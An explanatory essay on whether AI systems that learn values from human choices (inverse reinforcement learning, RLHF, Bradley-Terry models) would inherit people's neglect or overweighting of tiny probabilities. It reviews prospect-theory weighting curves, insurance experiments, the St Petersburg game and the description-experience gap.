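# Should AI systems that learn values from human choices inherit people's neglect of tiny probabilities?

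## Learning values from choices, and what it means to neglect a probability

Value learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour, so that an AI system can act on it. Designers use these methods because nobody can write out in advance everything a person cares about. All of them depend on some assumption about how people choose, and the usual assumption doesn't account for the way people treat very small probabilities oddly and sometimes ignore them.

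Suppose a person declines to pay 10 dollars for a precaution that would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident. An AI system that will later make safety decisions for this person has a record of the refusal. What should it conclude about how much the accident matters to them?

### From a choice to an estimate of value

Soares called the general challenge the *value learning problem*, a name that *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a framework that covers most attempts to solve it. The learner (the system or algorithm that infers the values) starts from what a person did and a list of the options they had. In the precaution case, the person could pay, or keep the money and run the risk. Sometimes the list is implicit and the learner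 has to work it out. For example, when someone switches a robot off, the alternative was to let it carry on.

The learner next needs a model of how people choose, which gives the probability of each choice a person might make, given a guess about what they value. The learner uses this model to infer values from choices. It starts with a range of candidate reward functions, each a numerical estimate of how good every outcome is for the person, and uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards the candidates that made the observed choice likely. Finally, it acts, aiming for outcomes that score well on its estimate.

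Two well-known techniques learn values from human choices. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies use to train chatbots, infers one from people's comparisons of answers. Both assume that a reward function describes human preferences well, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

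The model of choice normally starts from expected utility, the standard rule for choice under risk, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. In *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, Robinson and Botzen (2018) asked Dutch homeowners about a hypothetical house with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a flood that would do 60,000 euros of damage. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 60,000, or 6 euros a year. Someone who follows the rule and values every euro equally would pay up to that amount each year for full cover, and a risk-averse person would pay somewhat more. A learner can use the same arithmetic in reverse. If a person who follows the rule won't pay 10 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident, they must regard the accident as less bad than losing 100,000 dollars.

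Nobody follows a rule like this perfectly, so designers add noise. The usual formula makes the probability of choosing option A over option B a logistic function of the difference in their values:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B))))

Here V is the value of an option and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. When the two options are equally good the formula gives 50%. When β times the difference is 1 it gives about 73%, and at 3 about 95%. For pairs of options this is the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. With more options the same idea goes by *Boltzmann-rational* choice or multinomial logit, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. It's old, but it hasn't gone away: *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents Bradley-Terry as the standard framework for learning from pairwise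 preferences, while listing assumptions that real preferences often break. (One of them is that preferences never run in a circle.)

The noise in people's choices helps the learner infer how strongly they prefer one option to another. If people always picked the better option, the learner could infer from each choice only which option ranked higher. Because the formula ties the frequency of a choice to the size of the difference between the options, the learner can estimate roughly how close the call was for a person who declines the precaution seven times in ten, but not for one who declines every time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about an observer watching a person who is still working out how to act well. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards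 zero, it can at most learn which choice is best. To recover the actual rewards, it needs a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann-rational choice based on estimates that converge on the truth.

That matters a good deal here, because everyone already knows the person would rather not have an accident, and the question is how much they want to avoid one.

### Why the learner cannot skip the model of choice

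Without the assumptions, a learner can't discover from behaviour alone both what people want and how they go about getting it, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, biases included. They proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

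The proof is nearly trivial, because we can always posit a planner that produces the observed behaviour no matter what the person wants. Refusing the precaution therefore fits a sensible person who minds the accident only moderately, but it fits equally well a person who has no preferences and refuses by reflex, or one who reliably picks whichever option they judge to be worse. More observations don't help, since each of these explanations can match everything the person ever does. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simple explanations doesn't help either, because the implausible ones are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler.

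The designer breaks the tie by supplying an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because no amount of observation could establish them. Designers can safely assume that people mostly dislike accidents and mostly act accordingly. But how a learner interprets a response to a tiny probability still depends heavily on a modelling decision the designer made before seeing any data.

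The logistic formula is one such decision, and β is its only parameter for human error. This works for slips and lapses of attention, which scatter in both directions, but not for an error that always goes the same way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize noisily rational models in general for this, and they list the misjudging of high and low probabilities among the systematic departures that such models miss. One refusal of the precaution would barely change the estimate of a learner that allows for noise, but a thousand refusals would change it a lot. If people refuse because of a quirk in how they handle small chances, the extra data makes the learner more confident in a false conclusion.

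The learner can instead attribute the error to a *decision weight*, which is the influence that an outcome's probability actually has on a choice. Under expected utility, the decision weight of a 1-in-10,000 chance is 1 in 10,000. Psychologists and economists allow the weight to differ from the probability, and describe the relation with a *weighting function*, w(p), which turns a stated probability p into a decision weight. A person overweights an event if its decision weight is larger than its probability, and underweights it if the weight is smaller. Neglect is the limiting case of underweighting, in which a possible event has no influence on the choice.

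Once weights can differ from probabilities, the refusal shows only that the weight times the badness of the accident is less than 10 dollars. The person may consider the accident dreadful but give it a tiny weight, or consider it minor and give it a weight equal to its probability. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* that a learner that assumes expected utility can end up with a reward function that "conflates what users value with how they weight uncertainty".

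### Four explanations of one refusal

There are at least four possible explanations for why the person kept their 10 dollars, and a helpful system would respond differently to each.

Perhaps the person knew the odds of an accident were 1 in 10,000 and would hate to have one, but gave those odds little weight. If that weight is above zero, they would still pay if the accident were bad enough.

Or they may never have learned of the event. Someone who doesn't know the hazard exists thinks they are choosing between 10 dollars and nothing, not between 10 dollars and a small chance of disaster. A learner that lists "run the risk" as an option therefore misdescribes the choice. Jeon and colleagues raise this danger for any list of options the learner has to guess. This kind of ignorance need not be foolish. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, proposed that people who fail to insure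 against rare, large losses may still be maximising expected utility, because the cost of finding out the true probability can be enough to put them off. The useful response to such people is to tell them the probability.

Ignorance can't fully explain the neglect, though. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) reports an insurance experiment with large monetary stakes and very small chances of loss. Many participants would pay nothing for insurance even when the experimenters gave them the exact probability, and the share who paid nothing was smaller when the probability was vague.

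A third possibility is that the person treats any probability below a certain cut-off as zero. Economists who study insurance call this cut-off a *threshold level of concern*. In the version that Robinson and Botzen take from Kunreuther, each person sets a cut-off p* without being aware of it, and treats any risk that seems less likely than p* as if it could not happen. Philosophers discuss a deliberate form of the rule, called *threshold discounting* or Nicolausian discounting, and some defend it as reasonable. The difference matters later, because a rule that somebody has thought about and stands by has a better claim to respect than a cut-off they don't know they have. Under either form, making the accident worse would not change the person's answer, but making it more likely would, once the probability passed the cut-off.

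Some people do seem to ignore probabilities below a cut-off. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against a 4-dollar loss. Average bids stayed near the expected loss, except at the lowest probability, 1%, where some people bid zero and others bid far more than the expected loss. A smooth weighting curve shared by everyone would not produce this split. But the expected loss at 1% was only 4 cents, so some people may have bid zero because the sum was not worth the bother.

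The split itself complicates value learning. Designers often pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward function to all of them, but an average of the two camps describes nobody. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when people differ in this way, no finite set of pairwise comparisons can reveal how preferences are distributed among them; rankings of three or more options are necessary.

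Lastly, the accident may not matter much to this person. Then there is no neglect, the learner's first interpretation was right, and a system that kept urging precautions on them would be a nuisance. Behaviour alone doesn't settle whether someone is showing a bias or acting on a value. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) quotes Owain Evans, who studies how AI systems can learn preferences, on this difficulty. Suppose you promised to clean the house and then can't resist a last-minute party. "Is this a bias," he asks, "or your value of living for the moment?"

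Further choices can rule out some explanations for a refusal, as in the Dutch flood study. Robinson and Botzen presented 1,041 homeowners with nine risks, in which the chance of a flood rose from 1 in 10,000 to 95% and the damage stayed at 60,000 euros. At 1 in 10,000, 258 of them, about a quarter, would pay nothing for insurance. Of these, 59 still refused at 95%, and Robinson and Botzen set them aside as uninformative about thresholds. The other 199 were shown the odds, so they were not ignorant of the risk, and they paid for cover at higher probabilities, so the damage mattered to them. The remaining explanations are that they gave the small probability a low weight or that they ignored probabilities below a cut-off. The experiment can't distinguish between these because the damage never varied.

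There are reasons not to rely too heavily on those 199. The stakes were mostly hypothetical. One participant out of 624 received a real payment, at 1% of the amounts on the screen, and the remaining 417 had no chance of one. Nearly half of the 982 people in the main analysis at some point offered more to insure against a less likely flood than against a more likely one, which suggests that some were not concentrating. Three-quarters of the full sample also paid something at 1 in 10,000, so neglect, though common, was a minority habit in this group.

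### Sunstein's "probability neglect"

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the name "probability neglect" to a tendency that mostly has the opposite effect. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when an outcome stirs strong emotion, people attend to the outcome and stop attending to how likely it is. Because they neglect how small the probability is, they give the event far too much weight.

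His clearest evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. Participants said what they would pay to avoid a hypothetical study that carried some chance of a bad result. When the bad result was a 20-dollar penalty, the median payment was 1 dollar to avoid a 1% chance and 18 dollars to avoid a 99% chance, close to what expected utility recommends. When it was a short, painful electric shock, the medians were 7 dollars and 10 dollars, so the payment rose by less than half even though the probability was 99 times higher. If avoiding a near-certain shock is worth 10 dollars, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, which makes the 7-dollar median about 70 times too high.

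Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker evidence for the effect than the shock experiment did. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and some students read a plain description while others read a gruesome one. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173%, from about $71 to $194. With the gruesome description, it raised the average by 81%, from about $133 to $241. Sunstein had predicted this smaller increase, but he notes that the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

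The terminology is confusing, partly because of Sunstein himself. His article also applies "probability neglect" to people who treat a real risk as nonexistent. In a survey he cites, 90% of respondents said they wouldn't wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. That is neglect in the ordinary sense, and it might explain the refused precaution. Sunstein uses the word the same way in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, where he contrasts "neglect" of looming disasters with "hysteria" about them.

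The vividness effect makes a learner's job harder. Prospect theory, the leading descriptive account of choice under risk, gives each probability a decision weight. Sunstein and Zeckhauser observe that nothing in the 1979 version of the theory suggests that the ratio of those weights would change much with the nature of the risk or how it is described. The shock experiment suggests that it does. If so, a learner can't measure a person's weighting curve on small cash gambles and apply it to car crashes. The description alone could also change the choice in the precaution case. If the salesman had shown photographs of the wreckage, the same person might have paid the 10 dollars. A learner that assumed expected utility would then have concluded that the person regards the accident as at least as bad as losing 100,000 dollars.

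The refusal raises the factual question of whether a learner picks up the neglect, and the separate question of whether it should. A learner could copy the low weight the person gives to small probabilities and ignore small risks on their behalf. Less visibly, it could conclude that the accident matters little to the person, and then it would underprotect them even where an accident was likely. A perfect record of what people choose would still not answer the second question, which depends on whether ignoring a 1-in-10,000 chance is a mistake the person would want corrected or part of how they want to live.

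## How people treat small probabilities they are told about

A learner that lets decision weights differ from probabilities needs to know how they differ. Most researchers take their answer from prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight. The evidence comes mainly from *choices from description*, in which an experimenter states the outcomes and their probabilities. (People who have to learn the odds from past outcomes often behave differently, as the next section explains.)

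Prospect theory describes fairly well how a typical person responds to a stated chance of 5% or 50%. It is much less accurate for a chance of 1 in 10,000, partly because the experiments behind it didn't test chances that small, and partly because people's responses to rare risks vary so much that no typical response exists.

### The fourfold pattern

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions. On each trial a student chose between a gamble and a series of sure amounts, until the choices pinned down the sure amount that seemed exactly as good as the gamble. These were the median answers when 100 dollars was at stake:

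| Gamble | Expected value | Equally good sure amount (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 |
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 |

The students were risk-seeking about unlikely gains and likely losses, and risk-averse about likely gains and unlikely losses. Tversky and Kahneman call this the *fourfold pattern*, and 22 of the 25 students showed all of it. It would explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy, paying more than the expected value for each because they overweight a small probability.

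The students received a flat 25 dollars whatever they chose, so they may not have thought very hard. Tversky and Kahneman also cite an experiment with higher stakes, in which Kachelmeier and Shehata paid students in Beijing about three times their normal monthly income for a session. Those students valued a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value on average.

### Two formulas for the weighting curve

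To turn the pattern into numbers, Tversky and Kahneman fitted this weighting function:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

When δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. As δ falls below 1, small probabilities get more weight than their value and large ones get less. The median estimates were 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. At the estimate for losses, a 10% chance gets a weight of 0.17, a 50% chance gets 0.45 and a 90% chance gets 0.77.

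The theory also assigns a value to each outcome. In the median estimates, a gain of x dollars has a value of x^0.88, and a loss of x dollars counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain.

Tversky and Kahneman chose their formula because it was simple and fitted the data. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a different one from assumptions about how people choose. He started from an old puzzle, the *common-ratio effect*. Someone who prefers a sure 100,000 dollars to a coin toss for 300,000 may also prefer a 1-in-a-million chance of 300,000 to a 2-in-a-million chance of 100,000. In both choices the smaller prize is twice as likely as the larger one, so under expected utility the person should choose the same way both times. But one chance in a million feels almost the same as two, while a coin toss feels far worse than certainty.

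Prelec's main assumption concerns how this effect behaves when a person has to win several times in a row. Suppose someone considers 10,000 dollars for sure exactly as good as a 1/2 chance of 30,000, and a 1/2 chance of 10,000 exactly as good as a 1/6 chance of 30,000. (Under expected utility that 1/6 would have to be 1/4.) Now square all the probabilities, as if the person had to win each bet twice, and replace the 10,000 with whatever sure sum matches a 1/4 chance of 30,000. Prelec assumes that a 1/4 chance of this new sum will then be as good as a 1/36 chance of 30,000. With a few further conditions, the assumption leaves only one family of curves:

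w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1

Every curve in the family crosses the diagonal, where the weight equals the probability, at 1/e, or about 37%. Smaller values of α bend the curve more.

With α at 0.65, Prelec's curve is hard to tell apart from Tversky and Kahneman's over most of the range. Both give a 50% chance a weight of 0.45. Stott (2006) fitted 256 versions of prospect theory to experimental data, and the best-fitting one combined Prelec's curve with the logistic choice rule that value learning also uses. AI researchers already use both curves. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (Lepel and Barakat, 2024) gives them as the standard examples in a method for training systems to pursue what a prospect-theory decision-maker would want. The method takes the weighting function as given, and Lepel and Barakat suggest it could come from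 experts, surveys or earlier behavioural studies.

### Gambles with several outcomes

The 1979 version of the theory gave each outcome a weight based on its own probability, so many unlikely outcomes could together get too much weight. For example, a 10% chance of losing 100 dollars could be split into ten separate 1% chances of losing 100 dollars, 100.01 dollars, 100.02 dollars and so on. The 1992 curve for losses gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.17 and a 1% chance a weight of 0.04. Weighted separately, the ten losses would have a total weight of 0.40, more than twice that of the original 10% chance, even though the gamble has barely changed.

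The 1992 version avoids this by applying the curve w to cumulative probabilities. For each loss or gain, it uses the chance of one at least that large. An outcome's weight is the increase in w when its probability is added to that of the more extreme outcomes.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the method with a die. You roll once and win the number shown, in dollars, if it is even, or lose that amount if it is odd. The worst outcome is losing 5 dollars, and its weight is w(1/6), or 0.23. The chance of losing at least 3 dollars is 2/6, and w(2/6) is 0.35, so the weight of the 3-dollar loss is 0.35 − 0.23, or 0.12. The weight of the 1-dollar loss is w(3/6) − w(2/6), or 0.10. The gains of 6, 4 and 2 dollars have weights of 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08.

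Multiplying each weight by the value of its outcome gives 1.64 for the gains and −3.08 for the losses, a total of −1.44. So a person with the median estimates would refuse to play, although the game pays 50 cents on average.

All six outcomes of the die are equally likely, but the most extreme ones get about twice the weight of the rest. In the cumulative theory, whether people overweight an unlikely outcome depends on how extreme it is compared with the other possible outcomes. A loss with a 1% chance gets a weight of about 0.04 if it is the worst possible outcome, but only about 0.006 if it is in the middle of a range of other losses. A rare catastrophe is nearly always the worst possible outcome, so the theory predicts that people will give it far too much weight.

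### Extrapolating to one chance in a million

How much is too much depends on the formula. The two curves agree closely where experimenters have plenty of data and come apart below that:

| Stated probability | Tversky and Kahneman (losses, δ = 0.69) | Prelec (α = 0.65) | Prelec's weight is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 1% | 0.040 | 0.067 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | 0.0145 | 8 |
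| 1 in a million | 0.00007 | 0.0040 | 56 |

According to Tversky and Kahneman's curve, people treat a 1-in-a-million risk as if it were about 70 times more likely than it is. Prelec's curve puts the figure at about 4,000.

The 1992 experiment can't settle which is closer. Its probabilities ran from 1% to 99%, and Tversky and Kahneman call their formula a reasonably good approximation only between 5% and 95%. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is a hundredth of the smallest they tested. Even at 1%, the data were unreliable. The students would pay a median of $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200 and $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, so doubling the loss more than quadrupled the payment.

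Prelec plotted his curve down to one in a million, but he defends its shape there by appeal to the intuition that two chances in a million feel hardly different from one. That doubling raises the weight by only 20% on his curve, compared with about 60% on Tversky and Kahneman's. The intuition is plausible, but we can't infer how much weight people give to either chance from how they compare the two.

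The more serious problem is that both formulas give every small probability a weight larger than the probability itself. With any parameter value that produces the fourfold pattern, neither formula can represent a person who ignores a risk.

Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people either ignore very unlikely events or overweight them. Neugebauer (2010) points out in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* that, in their original theory, people first simplified a gamble, which could include discarding extremely unlikely outcomes, and then weighted what remained. Their smooth 1992 curve has no such cut-off, but they repeated the warning. Near the ends of the scale, they write, the function is "not well-behaved", and "very small probabilities can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". Applying the formula to a 1-in-10,000 accident therefore means using it in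 a range where they said it might fail completely.

### Insurance against rare losses

Slovic and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, found in a series of laboratory studies that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones.

Prospect theory with the 1992 estimates predicts that people overweight small probabilities rather than neglect them. A 10% chance of losing 100 dollars and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 10,000 dollars both have an expected loss of 10 dollars. A person who fits the median estimates would pay up to about 13 dollars to remove the first risk and up to about 44 dollars to remove the second.

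Slovic and colleagues discuss two possible explanations. One is that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so a loss of $10,000 seems much less than a hundred times as bad as a loss of $100. The calculation above already allows for some of this, though, and the prediction would reverse only if people were far less sensitive to large losses than Tversky and Kahneman's students were. The other is that people refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability falls below some threshold. According to Theil's *To Insure or not to Insure?*, later studies found a somewhat weaker effect and didn't explain it convincingly.

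Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, observe that people outside the laboratory often fail to insure against rare, large losses even when the terms are very favourable. This is good evidence that people go uninsured, but weak evidence about decision weights, because many of them may never have learned the odds.

Experiments that state the odds rule out that explanation. McClelland and colleagues found that bids for insurance split at a 1% chance of losing 4 dollars. They then ran a second experiment with the same probability and a loss of 40 dollars of real money. Bids split in a similar way, and the split persisted over 50 rounds.

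The larger loss makes it less likely that people bid zero only because the sum was trivial, but the expected loss was still just 40 cents a round. The 50 rounds are also a weaker test than they seem, because if each round carries an independent 1% chance of a loss, about 60% of 50-round runs contain no loss. Someone who bid zero throughout such a run would have saved money every round and had no reason to reconsider.

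Schade and colleagues found both extremes too, with large stakes and much smaller probabilities. Many people would pay nothing, but many others would pay surprisingly large amounts, and they would pay even more when the probability was vague. Vagueness therefore seems to make people worry more about a risk rather than dismiss it.

Adding random noise to a weighting curve that everyone shares doesn't explain the split either. Noise would scatter the bids around one central value, but wouldn't naturally produce one cluster at zero and another far above the expected loss.

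How the seller describes the policy also matters. Johnson, Hershey and colleagues (1993) found in *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* that changing the description could lead people to make hypothetical insurance choices that broke basic laws of probability. Their examples from real insurance markets suggest that people do the same when spending their own money. Whether someone dismisses a risk or overpays to avoid it may therefore depend partly on the description.

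### The St Petersburg game

The idea that people treat small probabilities as zero is much older than prospect theory, and it began with a gamble for gains. In 1713 the mathematician Nicholas Bernoulli proposed the problem that became the St Petersburg game. In its standard form, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets 1 ducat if heads comes on the first toss, and the prize doubles with each further toss. The chance that heads first comes on toss k is 1/2^k, and the prize is then 2^(k−1) ducats, so every possible length of game adds half a ducat to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even 20 ducats to play.

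Economics textbooks usually give the solution to the St Petersburg game from Nicholas's cousin Daniel, who argued that an extra ducat is worth less to someone who already has many. Nicholas preferred a solution based on an idea from his uncle James Bernoulli. James called an event *morally certain* if its probability was so close to certainty that nobody could perceive the difference, and *morally impossible* if its probability was as small as that difference. He wanted magistrates to set the threshold for moral certainty, so that judges would know whether 99/100 was enough or they needed 999/1000. Nicholas proposed that players treat anything less likely than 1 in 32 as impossible. Then only the first five terms count, and the game is worth 2.5 ducats.

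Later writers accepted the principle of ignoring small probabilities but proposed different levels below which to ignore them. *The Saint Petersburg Paradox and Its Solution* (Mattalia, 2025) recounts that the naturalist Buffon set the level at 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Daniel Bernoulli suggested 1 in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel later chose 1 in a million. The highest level proposed, including the original one, is more than 30,000 times the lowest, and none of these men had measured what players do.

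Neugebauer tried to measure it by capping the top prize at different amounts, which is the same as ending the game after a certain number of tosses. If people ignore everything below some probability, then allowing longer runs shouldn't change what they offer, because it only adds prizes they disregard.

In his largest experiment, researchers interviewed 361 people, mostly students, on the campus of the University of Hannover. Each person saw one version of the game, with all the prizes and probabilities written out, and named the most they would pay to play:

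| Maximum prize | Expected value | Median offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 | €2.63 | €1 | €1.39 |
| €16 | €3.00 | €2 | €2.58 |
| €32 | €3.50 | €3 | €3.56 |
| €50 | €3.78 | €3 | €3.17 |
| €100 | €4.28 | €3 | €4.82 |
| €1,000 | €5.98 | €3 | €5.91 |

The median offer rises until the top prize reaches 32 euros, which has a probability of 1 in 32, and then stays constant. Neugebauer concludes that people behave as if smaller probabilities were zero, as Nicholas Bernoulli had proposed.

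The average offer doesn't level off in the same way. It reaches 5.91 euros for the longest game, almost exactly the expected value. But a few very large offers raise the average, including one of 100 euros for a game that could pay at most 100. The offers were also hypothetical. When the interviewers then let people buy the game for 5 euros, only 19 of the 99 who had offered at least that much accepted.

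Real auctions gave similar results. When 232 economics students in Granada bid their own money, the median bid was 1.58 euros for a game with a 32-euro maximum and 2 euros for one with a 1,024-euro maximum, a difference that was not statistically significant. Prospect theory, with the 1992 estimates for gains, would value these games at about 5 and 20 euros. A dislike of losing the entry fee could lower both values, but it would not easily reduce a fourfold difference to 27%.

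So the curve fails badly here, but a general cut-off at 1 in 32 isn't the only alternative. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that none exists, and each of Neugebauer's comparisons among the longer games had less than an even chance of detecting a small one. He combines them to claim a 98.6% chance of detecting a small difference in at least one, but several of the comparisons share a group of participants, so they are not independent. Ordinary caution also keeps the bids down. In an experiment Neugebauer describes, Cox and colleagues offered thirty people games of one to nine tosses for 25 cents less than the expected value, and most were unwilling to play.

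In a comment quoted in the forum post *People neglect small probability events*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that neither risk aversion nor a general neglect of chances below 5% plausibly explains Neugebauer's results. He suspects that people instead limit how many possibilities they consider at once.

Other experiments support Hanson. Tversky and Kahneman's students valued a 1% chance of winning $200 at a median of $10, five times its expected value. People who ignored every chance below 1 in 32 would have valued it at nothing. The difference is that the $200 was the only prize in that gamble, while the rare prizes in the St Petersburg game come at the end of a long list. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that decision weights depend on the number of outcomes and how far apart they are. If so, a person might ignore a 1-in-100 risk listed among many others in a safety leaflet, but overpay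 to avoid the same risk when it is the only one a salesman mentions.

Neugebauer doesn't expect one cut-off to apply everywhere either. He quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought it reasonable to ignore the small chance of finding a dollar on the way to work, but thought no rational person would want to ignore a small chance of a great disaster. We can therefore infer little from the St Petersburg results about how the same students would treat a small risk of losing their home.

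### What an average weight hides

When a population contains both people who ignore a risk and people who exaggerate it, the average weight can look ordinary. Suppose 40% of people give a 1% chance of loss no weight at all, and the other 60% give it a weight of 0.066. The average is about 0.04, the same as on the 1992 curve, but nobody in this population gives the risk a weight near 0.04.

Using the median instead doesn't help much. In the same population the median weight is 0.066, so the typical person appears to exaggerate the risk. If the share who ignore the risk rose from 40% to 60%, the median would drop to zero and the typical person would appear to ignore it, even though most people had not changed.

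There are traces of the split even in the data behind the standard curve. When the probability of a loss was 10% or less, three of Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students usually preferred risking the loss to paying its expected value. These three were the only students who did not show the full fourfold pattern, and they can't be detected from the median estimates.

Groups can differ as well as individuals. In two small classroom auctions Neugebauer ran in Rome, eleven first-year master's students bid a median of 1 euro for the uncapped St Petersburg game, while nine MBA students bid a median of 6 euros for a version capped at 100 euros. A curve fitted to one class's bids would have predicted the other's poorly.

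People do not belong consistently to one camp, so a learner cannot simply work out which camp its user is in and interpret their choices accordingly. When Tversky and Kahneman's students valued the same gamble in different sessions, the correlation between their answers averaged only 0.55, and those gambles had ordinary probabilities. A single refusal to insure against a rare accident is therefore weak evidence that a person habitually ignores rare risks, and the same person might overpay for similar protection next week.

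## How people treat rare events they learn about from experience

People face most everyday risks without being told the odds. When they cross a busy road or put off backing up a computer, what they know of the danger comes mainly from what has happened so far. Psychologists call decisions like these *choices from experience*. In the laboratory, people who learn about a rare event this way usually give it less weight than people who read its probability, a difference called the *description-experience gap*.

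*Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) illustrates the gap with a childhood vaccine. Parents who look it up read that it causes a high fever in up to 1 child in 1,000 and a seizure in about 1 in 14,000. Their doctor knows the same figures but has also vaccinated many children and seen hardly any of these reactions, so the parents and the doctor may disagree about the vaccine.

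Much of the gap arises because people who learn from a few observations often never see the rare event. Researchers still disagree about whether people also give too little weight to rare events they have seen.

### The two-button experiment

Hertwig and colleagues tested 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of them read descriptions of pairs of options, such as a 10% chance of 32 points versus 3 points for sure, and picked one from each pair.

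The other half saw only two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press drew one outcome at random from the option behind that button, so one button might show 0, 0, 0, 32, 0 and the other 3, 3, 3. The students could press either button as often as they liked without winning or losing money. When they felt ready, they chose one button for a final draw that paid 2 cents a point.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Chose it when described | Chose it when sampled |
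|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4 (20% chance of nothing) | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 (20% chance of no loss) | Lose 3 for sure | 72% | 44% |

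In every row, the students who sampled chose as if the rare outcome mattered less. They were less keen on a rare prize and more willing to risk a rare loss. The groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every row except the third.

The gap between the two groups doesn't show by itself that either group weighted the rare outcome wrongly. A 10% chance of 32 points is worth 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the sure 3 points. Yet fewer than half of the students who read the odds chose it, which hardly suggests that they overweighted the rare outcome. The stakes were also low, since 32 points were worth 64 cents.

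### How large the gap is

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, collected 80 data sets from experiments of this kind, in which 4,400 people made 45,239 choices from experience and 2,208 people made 31,353 choices from description. Only 33 of the data sets allowed a direct comparison of the two modes. In those, choices consistent with underweighting the rare event were on average 9.7 percentage points more common when people sampled outcomes than when they were given descriptions. That difference is about a quarter of the one in the original experiment.

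The average combines two types of choice with very different results. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, and grew as the rare outcome became rarer, but it almost disappeared when both options were risky. A second measure, based on how many choices prospect theory predicts correctly, still showed a noticeable gap for two risky options, though a smaller one. Someone deciding whether to pay 10 dollars to remove a risk of an accident is choosing between a sure cost and a gamble, so the 20-point figure is more relevant to that decision.

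Paying people according to their choices had no detectable effect on the gap, but practice narrowed it over a series of problems.

### Why small samples hide rare events

People in these experiments typically stopped after 20 draws, about ten from each option. In 36% of trials, they stopped before seeing every possible outcome.

If an event has probability p and the draws are independent, the chance of missing it in n draws is (1 − p)^n. For a 5% event and ten draws, this is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance rises quickly as events become rarer:

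| Probability of the event | Chance of missing it in 10 draws | In 20 draws | In 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% | less than 0.01% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99% |

A household that faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flood each year has a 99.5% chance of going 50 years without one. Its chance of seeing at least one flood would reach 50% only after about 6,900 years.

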